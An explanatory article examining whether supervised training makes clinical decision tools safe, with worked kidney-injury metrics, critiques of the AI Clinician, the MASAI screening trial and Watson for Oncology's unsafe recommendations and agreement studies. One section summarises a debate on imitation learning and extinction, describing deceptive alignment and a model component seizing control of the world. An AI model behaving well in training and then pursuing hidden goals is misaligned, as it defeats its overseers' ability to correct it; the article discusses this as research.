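# Does supervised training make deployed AI safe? Evidence from clinical decision tools

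## What is supervised training, and why is it said to make a clinical tool safe?

Clinical decision tools are computer programs that take in facts about a patient and return a risk score, a warning or a suggested treatment. Hospitals use them to spot infections early, choose cancer drugs and decide which patients get extra nursing. Some follow rules that doctors wrote. Developers build many others through supervised training. They fit a model to thousands of past cases, each pairing facts about a patient with a recorded answer, and the model then predicts the answer for new patients.

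Supervised training takes its name from those recorded answers. They are also the basis of an argument for trusting it, which is that a tool should be safe if it learned from human answers and gets few of them wrong. Researchers and journalists have examined several such tools in use, including IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments; sepsis alerts from the hospital software company Epic; and a risk score that American health systems used to allocate extra care. To judge the argument against their findings, we need to know what the training does and what a good test result means.

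### A small hospital example

Suppose a hospital wants to predict each morning which patients will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within two days. It has the records of 10,000 past patients. From each record, a programmer extracts the inputs, which are the patient's age, blood pressure, current drugs and latest blood level of creatinine as recorded by eight in the morning. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. The programmer then adds the label, the recorded answer that the model should predict, which is "yes" if creatinine rose by 50% or more in the next 48 hours and "no" otherwise.

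In its simplest form, the model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights are arbitrary at the start, so the probabilities are useless. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is a penalty for disagreeing with the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. For a patient whose label is "yes", a prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. An algorithm finds a small change to each weight that would lower the average loss over the training patients, makes the change and repeats until the average stops falling. Developers usually then freeze the weights to produce a locked model, which stays the same in use until someone updates it.

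The loss depends only on the prediction and the label. Whether the patient recovered or a doctor found the warning useful affects the weights only if someone included it in the label.

A model with enough weights can fit its training cases by memorising their quirks. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* retells a parable by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a neural network correctly sorts 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks from 50 of empty forest, but this doesn't show that it will sort a new photograph correctly. Developers therefore hold some cases back. The hospital might train on 8,000 patients, use 1,000 to choose between versions of the model, and keep the last 1,000 for one final test. Here are invented results for those last 1,000 patients.

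| Predicted risk | Patients | Injury recorded | No injury recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 693 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 85% | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. It is perfect in this table, where 16 of the 80 patients with a predicted risk of 20% had the injury.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 50 injured and 950 uninjured patients make 47,500 possible pairs. The injured patient has the higher score in 37,157 of them, and the two tie in 7,826. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.86.

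A nurse cannot act on either figure, so the hospital still has to pick an alert threshold, the score at which the tool sends a warning. At a threshold of 20%, the tool flags 100 patients, of whom 33 have the injury. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, is 33 out of 50, or 66%. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 33 out of 100, or 33%. At a threshold of 5%, the tool catches 43 of the 50 injuries, but it flags 300 patients and the PPV drops to 14%.

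A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If every predicted risk were halved, the ranking would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.86, but with the threshold still at 20%, only the top 20 patients would set off an alert and sensitivity would fall to 34%. The plain error rate is an even worse guide. With the original predictions and a 20% threshold, the tool makes 84 errors (17 missed injuries and 67 false alarms), while a program that never flagged anybody would make only 50, all of them missed injuries.

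### What "supervision" refers to

In machine learning, "supervised" refers only to the labels. These don't have to come from a person's judgement. In the kidney example, a laboratory analyser produced them.

Teaching by experts is more demanding. Named specialists write training cases or correct a model's answers to teach it to decide as they would. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York taught Watson for Oncology roughly this way.

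Clinical review happens after training, when the tool is in use. A doctor or nurse accepts or rejects each output before it affects the patient's care. How much this protects patients depends on what the reviewer can know. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), a paper on the difference between overseeing AI and controlling it, criticises the common picture of a human as either inside or outside a decision loop for focusing on decisions and actions and neglecting the "orient" phase, the work of making sense of a situation, where almost all of the complexity lies. A doctor who sees a score of 20% and a "dismiss" button is in the loop but may have little to judge the score by.

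Writers on AI risk use "supervised" even more broadly. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) assert that "unsupervised development is categorically less safe than supervised development". They are discussing the worry that a small group might build a dangerous system without anyone watching, so "supervised" here refers to oversight of developers. A reader who knows the term from machine learning could easily mistake the claim for a finding about training methods.

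The same confusion occurs in medical marketing. "The kidney tool uses supervised learning" is true. A salesperson shortens this to "trained under supervision", and a hospital board, picturing senior doctors at work, takes it to mean "supervised by clinicians". No one has lied, but the board now believes in a safeguard that may not exist. The confusion can also go the other way, when a vendor who is asked about weak labels replies that a doctor makes the final decision. That may be true, but it is a claim about review, and a test on old records provides no evidence about how well doctors review the tool's output.

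### The argument and its sources

Set out in full, the argument would run as follows.

1. The tool learned from answers that qualified people recorded or approved.
2. On patients held back from training, its predictions seldom disagreed with such answers.
3. A tool that makes few errors helps patients and rarely harms them.
4. Where it does err, a clinician will notice, because the clinician still decides.
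5. The tool is therefore safe to use.

This argument is a reconstruction. Different people have asserted separate steps of it, mostly in 2016 and 2017, but none of the companies and advocates who come closest to it asserts them all. It is also not a standard argument in the wider debate about AI. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts about 35 objections to worrying about AI into six groups, and supervised training is not among the objections. The closest ones are that AI can be just a tool and that people can reprogram it if they dislike what it does.

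IBM, which was then selling Watson to hospitals, had the most to say. In the summer of 2016 the White House asked for views on the future of AI, and the company replied with an essay. PYMNTS's *IBM Schools White House On AI* quotes a passage suggesting that the world's growing stock of digital information may hold the secret to defeating cancer. The essay's closing summary, which WRAL TechWire reprinted, describes the risks as "often overstated" and manageable. Guruduth Banavar, IBM's chief science officer for cognitive computing, gave the company's view on trust in a blog post that August, *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Banavar (2016) wrote that people will come to trust AI through experience, as they trust a cash machine to register a deposit or a car to stop when they brake.

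The comparison with driving is weaker than it looks, because a driver who brakes finds out within a second whether the brakes work. If a doctor stops a drug after a kidney alert and the patient stays well, the doctor cannot tell whether the alert was false or stopping the drug prevented an injury. Experience with a clinical tool may therefore make doctors more confident in it without teaching them much about how reliable it is.

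IBM was more careful in a longer paper, *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems* (September 2016). In it, Banavar conceded that training data can introduce bias and that a system that learns values by observing people may learn from skewed data. He asked for extensive field tests before wide release and continued checks under human oversight afterwards. The paper does not give supervised training as a reason for trust, so it would be unfair to attribute the full argument to him.

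The claim about human judgement comes from David Kenny, the IBM executive in charge of Watson, who wrote an open letter to the US Congress on 27 June 2017. *IBM Watson SVP to Congress*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that he presented AI as a way to augment human decisions. Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks* quotes his line "Critical decisions require human judgement, morals and intuition", after which he added that AI does not change this. He also argued that real-world experience with the technology, such as IBM's, gave no support to fear-mongering. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds and promotes research on AI risk, told Gizmodo that the line about judgement would be true if things went well, but that getting a system to stop and hand back control at the right moment takes hard work. Tallinn had far more autonomous machines in mind than a hospital alert, but his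 objection still applies because Kenny's sentence covers who ought to decide, not whether that person will be able to.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives the plainest statement of the claim that making few errors leads to benefit. ITIF (2016) argued that AI systems will make fewer errors than people do, because "otherwise they will not be used", and that this will be a boon to mankind. The argument assumes that buyers can count a tool's errors before they buy it and will reject it if there are too many. It also assumes that all errors are equally serious, but a missed kidney injury is clearly worse than a needless blood test.

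In a reply published in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Chris Nicholson of the AI company Skymind gave a more medical version. He wrote that an algorithm can train on more X-rays of cancer patients than any doctor sees in a lifetime, and so may pick up signs of a tumour that a person would miss. Because it never tires, it could also serve as an "automated second opinion" and keep exhausted staff from making fatal mistakes. His case for safety rests on the volume of examples. Like Kenny, he relies on one party to catch what the other misses, but he has the algorithm check the doctor rather than the reverse.

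Among later health AI companies, the closest match is a statement by an investor. In *Investing in Hippocratic AI* (May 2023), Julie Yoo and Justin Larkin of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced its backing of Hippocratic AI, a start-up that builds conversational programs for patients. They credited the start-up with a "safety-first ethos" and cited, among other things, training on feedback from a panel of healthcare professionals. This training is supervision in the sense of expert teaching, and they offer it as evidence of safety. But they also cite professional certification, limit the product to non-diagnostic conversation, and say that passing a medical board exam does not make a model ready for real use.

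Other large companies warned in 2016 against relying on training alone. In replies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Google pointed out that algorithms can draw wrong conclusions from partial or biased examples, and Microsoft wanted research on staged study, testing and reporting for safety-critical uses, "akin to FDA clinical trials". Brookings' *Key public policy issues for cognitive computing systems* listed as an open question how far such systems must progress in their learning before they are ready for deployment. IBM has since moved in the same direction. Its *What is AI safety?* lists bias detection, robustness testing and human oversight as separate measures.

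### From a low test error to a safe tool

If the kidney tool did well in its test, the hospital knows that its predictions will match the label about as often as before for similar patients whose inputs are recorded the same way. Even this is approximate, because the test included only 50 injuries and its result is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 52% to 78%.

The hospital wants to know whether patients will fare better with the tool than without it. To infer this from the test result, it has to assume that the labels match patients' real conditions, that next year's patients will resemble last year's, that the inputs available at eight in the morning will match those in the finished record, and that correct predictions will benefit patients. Any of these assumptions can be false without changing the test result.

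The target, meaning what the users of a tool want to know or achieve, is kidney damage. A rise in creatinine is a proxy target, a label that developers choose because it is easy to record and seems to track the target. It enters the record only if someone orders a second blood test. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 patients had injuries that no one measured. Their label is "no", and the model, having trained on many such cases, gives them low scores. Real sensitivity is then 33 out of 70, or 47%, while the test report still shows 66%. More data from this hospital would not help, because ten times as many records would contain ten times as many unmeasured injuries. In comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office, IBM described AI as a technology whose results improve with exposure to more data sets, which is generally right if "results" means agreement with the label.

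The patients and medical practice where the tool is used must also resemble those in the training data. A difference between the two is called a deployment shift. Suppose the hospital lends its tool to a surgical clinic where 1% of patients suffer kidney injury instead of 5%. If the tool separates sick patients from well ones exactly as before, 1,000 patients will produce about 7 true alerts and 70 false ones. The PPV falls from 33% to about 9%, though the model and its AUROC have not changed. Testing on held-back patients from the same hospital cannot reveal this drop. Detecting it requires external validation, which tests the model on patients from places or periods not used to build it.

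The timing of an input matters just as much. In the same 2016 replies, a software trade association described research on premature babies in which vital signs steadied up to 24 hours before an infection, which made them a useful input because doctors still had time to step in. Suppose instead that the kidney model uses orders for a kidney specialist, and that for 20 of its 33 correct alerts the order came first. Those 20 alerts came after clinician recognition, the point at which staff suspect the injury. Staff learned something new from the alerts about only 13 patients out of 50, yet all 33 alerts count as successes in the test. This problem is called label leakage, in which an input gives away the answer in testing but arrives too late to help in use.

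Last, acting on the prediction has to help the patient. Suppose staff respond to every alert by stopping a drug that strains the kidneys. If this helps one in five of the 33 patients truly at risk and harms one in twenty of the 67 who were not, between six and seven patients benefit and between three and four are harmed. Now suppose most of these patients badly need the drug, so that stopping it helps only one in twenty of those at risk. Fewer than two patients then benefit and between three and four are still harmed, so the hospital would do better to switch the tool off, even though its predictions have not changed.

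## Which failures does supervised training prevent?

The kidney tool could fail in any of these ways, but its design rules out some other dangers. The strongest case for a locked supervised model is that developers can build it without experimenting on anyone, it behaves the same way until someone updates it, and outsiders can measure how often it is wrong. These claims don't establish whether patients do better.

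Supervised training avoids experimenting on patients because the correct answers are already in the records. Early in training, the kidney model may assign a 1% risk to a patient who was dying, but the only consequence is a large training loss. A system that learned by trial and error on the ward would have to give some patients bad treatments to find out which treatments are bad.

A locked model also returns the same score for the same inputs every time. If a nurse reports a strange score in March, an engineer can reproduce it in June by entering the same values, and a test of that version still applies to the one running on the ward. This benefit comes from locking the model and has little to do with supervised training. Developers can lock a model trained by any method, and they can retrain a supervised model every night.

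Supervision matters most for the error rate. A model's new predictions can't change labels that were already recorded, so anyone with the model and some labelled records can count how often it disagrees with the labels, then count again after retraining to see whether the disagreements fell. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran this kind of test on Sepsis Watch, a Duke Health model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. They used data from emergency department patients at Summa Health, a different health system.

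### Learning treatments from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions. The designers define a reward, which is a numerical score for what happens after the actions. An algorithm then searches for the policy, or rule for choosing an action in each situation, that yields the most reward over time. The approach suits intensive care, where records don't show which dose was correct and each decision affects the next.

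In 2018 a team led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, which learned to dose intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels) for patients with sepsis. The team cut each patient's record into four-hour steps and sorted the steps into 750 typical patient states. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gave 25 possible actions. They then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action and used the counts to build a simulated intensive care unit. The algorithm computed which action in each state led to the most reward. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not.

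The AI Clinician did not experiment on patients either, because it learned entirely from old records. Jeter, Josef and colleagues wrote in their critique of the system, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), that trial and error on real patients would be "patently unethical". Supervised training therefore has an advantage here only over systems that learn from live patients.

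Supervised training has a bigger advantage in testing. On records from 128 other intensive care units, the developers estimated the median value of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' treatment at 56.9, on the same scale as the reward. But the AI Clinician had treated none of those patients, and each record shows only what happened after the dose the doctor gave. The developers therefore had to use importance sampling to estimate the policy's value. This method gives most weight to patients whose doctors chose what the policy would have chosen, and almost none to the others.

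An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are mildly ill and 5% of them die, while 200 are severely ill and 40% of them die, so the overall death rate is 12%. The doctors give vasopressors to all the severely ill patients and 200 of the mildly ill ones. A policy of never giving vasopressors matches the doctors' decisions only for the other 600 mildly ill patients, of whom 5% died. The policy therefore seems to cut the death rate from 12% to 5%, even though it would withhold vasopressors from every severely ill patient.

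Jeter and colleagues found a similar result in the developers' graphs. Giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of 500 versions of the model. They suspected that the AI Clinician's high score had the same cause. When a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors, but it dropped out of the AI Clinician's score if the AI Clinician would have chosen a different treatment.

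The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They dismissed the no-drug result because the method had scored that policy only on the healthiest patients, and noted that the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than the doctors had given. This answers only part of the criticism, because deaths can drop out of the score of any policy that departs from what doctors did. By explaining the result this way, they also concede that the method can give a lethal policy a high score. Their own figures show that the AI Clinician often departed from what doctors did. In 237 of the 750 states, no more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action.

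Even without this bias, the estimate would rest on few patients. Seventy-two hours of treatment contain 18 four-hour steps. If doctors agreed with a policy 80% of the time at each step, independently, they would agree at all 18 for fewer than 2% of patients. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote, reported that a cohort of 3,855 patients gave an effective sample of only a few dozen for one sepsis policy.

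The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues argued that a model rewarded only for survival never learns how vasopressors affect blood pressure. Their reconstruction of the model recommended no treatment during hours when a patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the reconstruction used a different model and a much narrower group of patients. They added that higher blood pressure targets had not reduced deaths in trials, and that aiming for good short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. I think most readers would side with the developers, because a reward for blood pressure alone could teach a model to overdose patients on vasopressors, as Gottesman and colleagues warned.

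The critics' objection to the four-hour steps was stronger. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a dose of a vasopressor. The summary for that step then shows normal pressure and a vasopressor, which makes the drug look suitable for patients who don't need it. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got the best overall results with steps of one and two hours. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that grouping data into fixed intervals made models perform worse in a diabetes simulator, and that standard evaluation on old records can fail to detect the problem.

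A reward can also reflect factors other than treatment. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained a policy to choose anti-clotting drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, with a reward based mainly on disability after three months. One version appeared to outperform the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002. But people who arrive with severe strokes tend to end up more disabled whatever drug they get, so the reward partly measured how ill they were at the start. When Rhee removed the part of the reward predictable from patients' condition on arrival, the apparent gain shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

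The AI Clinician's developers have since counted some of its errors directly. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. Across 984,269 recorded decision points, doctors made 21,489 such decisions and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty for each hazard, the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total. Some of the doctors may have had good reasons that the records don't show. But the count doesn't depend on guessing how patients would have fared, because experts had in effect supplied labels by specifying beforehand which decisions were wrong.

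Veeva's trial listing *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan to run the system in real time in four British intensive care units. It follows an earlier study in which off-duty doctors looked at the system's output.

### Breast screening, where the label is close to the target

A supervised tool's error count is only as reliable as its labels, and breast screening has unusually reliable ones. Screening looks for cancer, and a developer can label a mammogram with a pathologist's finding of cancer in a tissue sample. A billing code is a less direct record of the patient's condition. Staff enter it to get paid, so it depends on whether the patient sought care, what the doctor wrote down and which codes the insurer accepts. It may also name a disease that the doctor was only testing for.

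Confirmed cancer is still an imperfect label, because a cancer that everyone missed is first labelled "no", like the kidney injuries that no one measured. Screening programmes can correct many of these labels by waiting until the missed cancers are diagnosed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) counted these interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Doctors diagnose interval cancers between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, after screening has missed them.

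MASAI is a randomised trial in Sweden of Transpara, an AI tool made by ScreenPoint Medical. The researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

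Earlier results from the trial showed a 29% higher rate of cancer detection with 44% less reading work, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical’s Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial*. These results were encouraging but inconclusive, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. Interval cancers are a tougher test because screening missed them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports final rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

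ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction. In absolute terms it is about 82 cancers against 93, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. What the trial established is non-inferiority, meaning that screening with AI was not worse than standard screening by more than a margin that the researchers had fixed in advance. There was firmer evidence of improvement in sensitivity, which was higher than the 73.8% of standard screening (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, as epocrates reports.

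False alarms were no more common in the AI group, and the tool saved the radiologists a lot of work. At least one radiologist still read every scan, however, so the trial supports radiologists using the tool but doesn't show how it would perform alone.

### Imitation learning and human extinction

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced supervised model would be unlikely to cause human extinction if its developers trained it to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept extinction. A model that took control and then accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, which training discourages. They contrast such a model with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible.

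Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, several of which involve a component inside the imitator that pursues its own goals. Yudkowsky suggested that an imitator must choose where to direct its attention to predict accurately, and that whatever makes those choices might seize control of the world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a component would only have seen its choices affect a computation, so it would have no reason to adopt the more complicated belief that its choices affect the outside world. Yudkowsky also argued that a model able to imitate human planning must contain the ability to plan. They reply that working out a plan is not the same as carrying it out.

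Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a component behaves well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that a component whose only function was to approve the imitation would add nothing to accuracy, so further training would gradually remove it. They admit that this depends on how the model is built.

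The other objections concern how a model might explain its training data. Paul Christiano suggested that a predictor might take seriously the idea that its data came from intelligent beings who planned to insert harmful outputs later. The paper replies that simpler explanations fit the same data. David Krueger argued that "achieve this goal perfectly" can be a simpler description than "achieve it as a human would". The paper answers that a model clever enough to take over the world could tell the difference between the two. In a story by Gwern Branwen, a model comes to believe it is a character in a story about AI takeover, but a model imitating a human author could not write a takeover plan that worked.

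A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion objected to their weakest premise, saying that people may have failed to take over the world only because they lacked the ability. Their argument also does not cover the leading language models, which *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes as reinforcement learning agents that training keeps close to a purely predictive model.

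Even if the argument is correct, a hospital cannot rely on it to show that a tool is safe. The argument is about extinction, which nobody feared from the kidney tool, since it outputs a probability. More importantly, the argument rules out an AI takeover because people don't take over the world, and that reasoning doesn't extend to missed diagnoses, which are common among people. If a doctor misses one in five cases of sepsis, a perfect imitator of that doctor would too.

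## Did teaching by cancer specialists make Watson for Oncology safe?

Watson for Oncology learned to imitate specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), one of the most respected cancer hospitals in the United States. It should have been safe if good teachers were enough to make a clinical tool safe.

A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details and clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". The software took in more than 100 facts about each patient, according to The Hospitalist. It then sorted treatments into recommended (green), alternative (orange) and unsuitable (red), and showed published studies in support.

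### How the specialists taught it

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a September 2017 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, describes a training session on bladder cancer. Five IBM engineers met three MSK oncologists, who specialised in surgery, radiation and drugs, to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon, Tim Donahue, said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation specialist, said "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence", but the doctors still had to pick a colour for each treatment.

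Watson's green colour is a label that records what these doctors would prescribe, which may not be the treatment that would do the patient most good. The two will usually match where large trials have settled the matter. Elsewhere the label is an opinion, but it isn't marked as one in the model's training. Suppose six out of ten specialists would operate on a certain patient and four would give more chemotherapy. If one specialist does the teaching, Watson will show one of these options in green, and the user will not learn that experts are split. Users could easily take the colour as a sign of strong evidence. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) describes a green treatment as one with "obvious evidence" behind it.

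MSK's doctors were open about their influence on Watson. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called it "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. This is a fair defence of asking experts where trials are lacking, but Watson received that experience only through the doctors' preferences. The training did not use records of which patients had lived or died, so if the doctors favoured a treatment that didn't work, Watson would learn to favour it too.

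The published studies that Watson displayed did not correct for this, because the software searched for them separately and they did not affect its recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when it had. The study that Watson displayed in support covered patients whose cancer had spread, so it did not apply to the patients for whom Watson was recommending the drug.

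Some hospitals misunderstood whose advice they were buying. A medical director at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida said he described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation". Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM Watson Health, said the sheer amount of data removed any bias from Memorial Sloan Kettering. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

### What IBM's own slides reported

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) draws on parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, then the deputy health chief of IBM Watson Health, gave to colleagues in June and July 2017. It reports that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Norden largely blamed the training. One or two doctors had taught the system for each type of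 cancer, using "synthetic" cases of patients that MSK doctors had made up. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and no statistician had advised on the numbers. Some of MSK's recommendations also departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which many oncologists consult.

There are good reasons to invent patients. MSK replied that old records show treatments that may no longer be the standard of care, and that invented cases let it cover more treatment options than its own patients had received. Doctors can also include a rare complication as often as they like. But an invented patient has only the complications its author thinks of. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher, told STAT that he would want proof that the cases represented real patients.

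Buyers would have struggled to find out whether the training cases were real or invented. According to MSK, developers trained the system on real patients' records in 2014, before IBM decided that invented cases worked better. Yet IBM's website still referred to "thousands of historical cases" in February 2017. In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president at IBM, said that Watson had taken in all of MSK's data on past patients and their results.

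In the most alarming example in the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning that it can cause severe or fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

The published accounts contain no explanation of how this happened. Perhaps too few of the invented lung cancer patients were bleeding for the model to learn the exception. A hand-written rule could have blocked the recommendation, much as penalties for specified hazards later made the AI Clinician recommend dangerous doses less often.

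MSK said it believed that the recommendation came up in system testing and that no real patient received it. It added that the episode showed why testing matters and why the tool should supplement a doctor's judgement. IBM pointed to 11 software releases in the previous year, which had added national guidelines for several cancers. It also told Fortune that STAT's account was "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*).

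MSK's reply matters because testing is meant to catch dangerous errors. But it addresses only this one recommendation, and customers had reported other faulty ones while IBM was selling the product. IBM's updates may well have fixed many of them, but a hospital would have needed to test each new version to know.

Updating Watson was slow. Mark Kris, MSK's lead trainer, said that the treatment guidelines for all patients with metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week after a conference presentation. Watson's recommendations could not reflect the change until someone added new literature and cases.

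### What the agreement studies measured

IBM's main evidence for Watson came from concordance studies, which count how often its recommendations match doctors' decisions. The best known took place at Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice on 638 breast cancers with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss difficult cases together, and reported 93% agreement.

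Enrico Coiera, a specialist in health informatics, criticized that figure in *Journal Review* (2018). The board had made its original decisions between 2014 and 2016, and Watson gave its advice in 2016. On the first comparison, the two agreed in 73% of cases. The researchers then asked the board to reconsider only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, without showing it Watson's answer. They sensibly wanted to allow for drugs and guidelines that had appeared in the meantime. But the board might also have changed its mind about cases where it had originally agreed with Watson, and the researchers didn't ask it to reconsider those. The second comparison could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

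Reconsidering only the disagreements can greatly inflate agreement. Suppose a tool and a tumour board each choose between two treatments by tossing a coin. They will agree on about 500 of 1,000 patients. If the board then tosses its coin again for the 500 disagreements, it will match the tool on about 250 of them. Agreement rises from about 50% to 75%, although the choices are still random. If the board had reconsidered all 1,000 patients, agreement would have stayed at about 50%.

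At Manipal, the second review removed about 127 of roughly 172 disagreements. New drugs probably explain some of these changes, but the study's design cannot separate them from ordinary changes of mind. IBM Watson Health's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, which gives a preliminary figure of 90%, nevertheless presents the rise in agreement as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science. Agreement was only 45% in metastatic breast cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body, but the same post states that "Watson wasn't wrong" and attributes the gap to doctors overriding sound advice because of a patient's circumstances. That may be true of many patients. But if agreement is treated as proof that Watson is right and disagreement is explained by patients' circumstances, no result could count against Watson.

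The definition of agreement was also generous. A case counted as a match if the board's choice appeared anywhere among Watson's green or orange options. The paper did not report how many orange options there were, and a longer list makes a match more likely. When Coiera counted only green options, agreement on the first comparison was 46%. He also noted that two senior trainees had read the records and chosen which facts to enter, so part of Watson's success may have been due to their work.

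Norden co-wrote the paper. According to the 2017 slides, IBM's agreement studies in general were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

Elsewhere the results varied widely. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports high agreement at a Shanghai hospital. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports much lower agreement for stomach cancer in Qingdao, also in China. The table compares these results with Manipal's, the pooled rates that Zhou and colleagues calculated from nine studies, and a Danish figure that STAT reported.

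| Setting | Cancer | Patients | Green or orange | Green only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, first comparison | Breast | 638 | 73% | 46% | Coiera |
| Manipal, after second review | Breast | 638 | 93% | not given | Somashekhar and colleagues |
| Shanghai | Colorectal | 250 | 91% | not given | *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* |
| Qingdao | Stomach | 235 | 54.5% | 43% | Tian and colleagues |
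| Pooled studies | Several | 1,807 (green or orange); 2,463 (green only) | 81.5% | 52.7% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Copenhagen | Not given | Not given | about 33%, definition not given | not given | Scientific American |

The Danish figure of 33% comes from an unpublished study that doctors at Copenhagen's Finsen Centre described to STAT, so outsiders cannot check which patients it covered or what counted as a match. *Kunstig intelligens og innovation i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a report by IBM Danmark and Region Hovedstaden, the Copenhagen region, on seven months of their collaboration, confirms that they tried out Watson at the centre. The hospital dropped the project. Leif Jensen, the centre's director, complained that Watson relied too heavily on American research.

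### Why agreement fell away from New York

In Qingdao, much of the disagreement arose because Watson did not offer SOX, a drug combination that doctors there often use to treat stomach cancer. SOX pairs oxaliplatin with S-1, a drug that features in Japanese guidelines. Tian and colleagues calculated that adding SOX to Watson's options would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9%. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that adding two drugs commonly used in China would have raised agreement on lung cancer from 65.8% to 93.2%.

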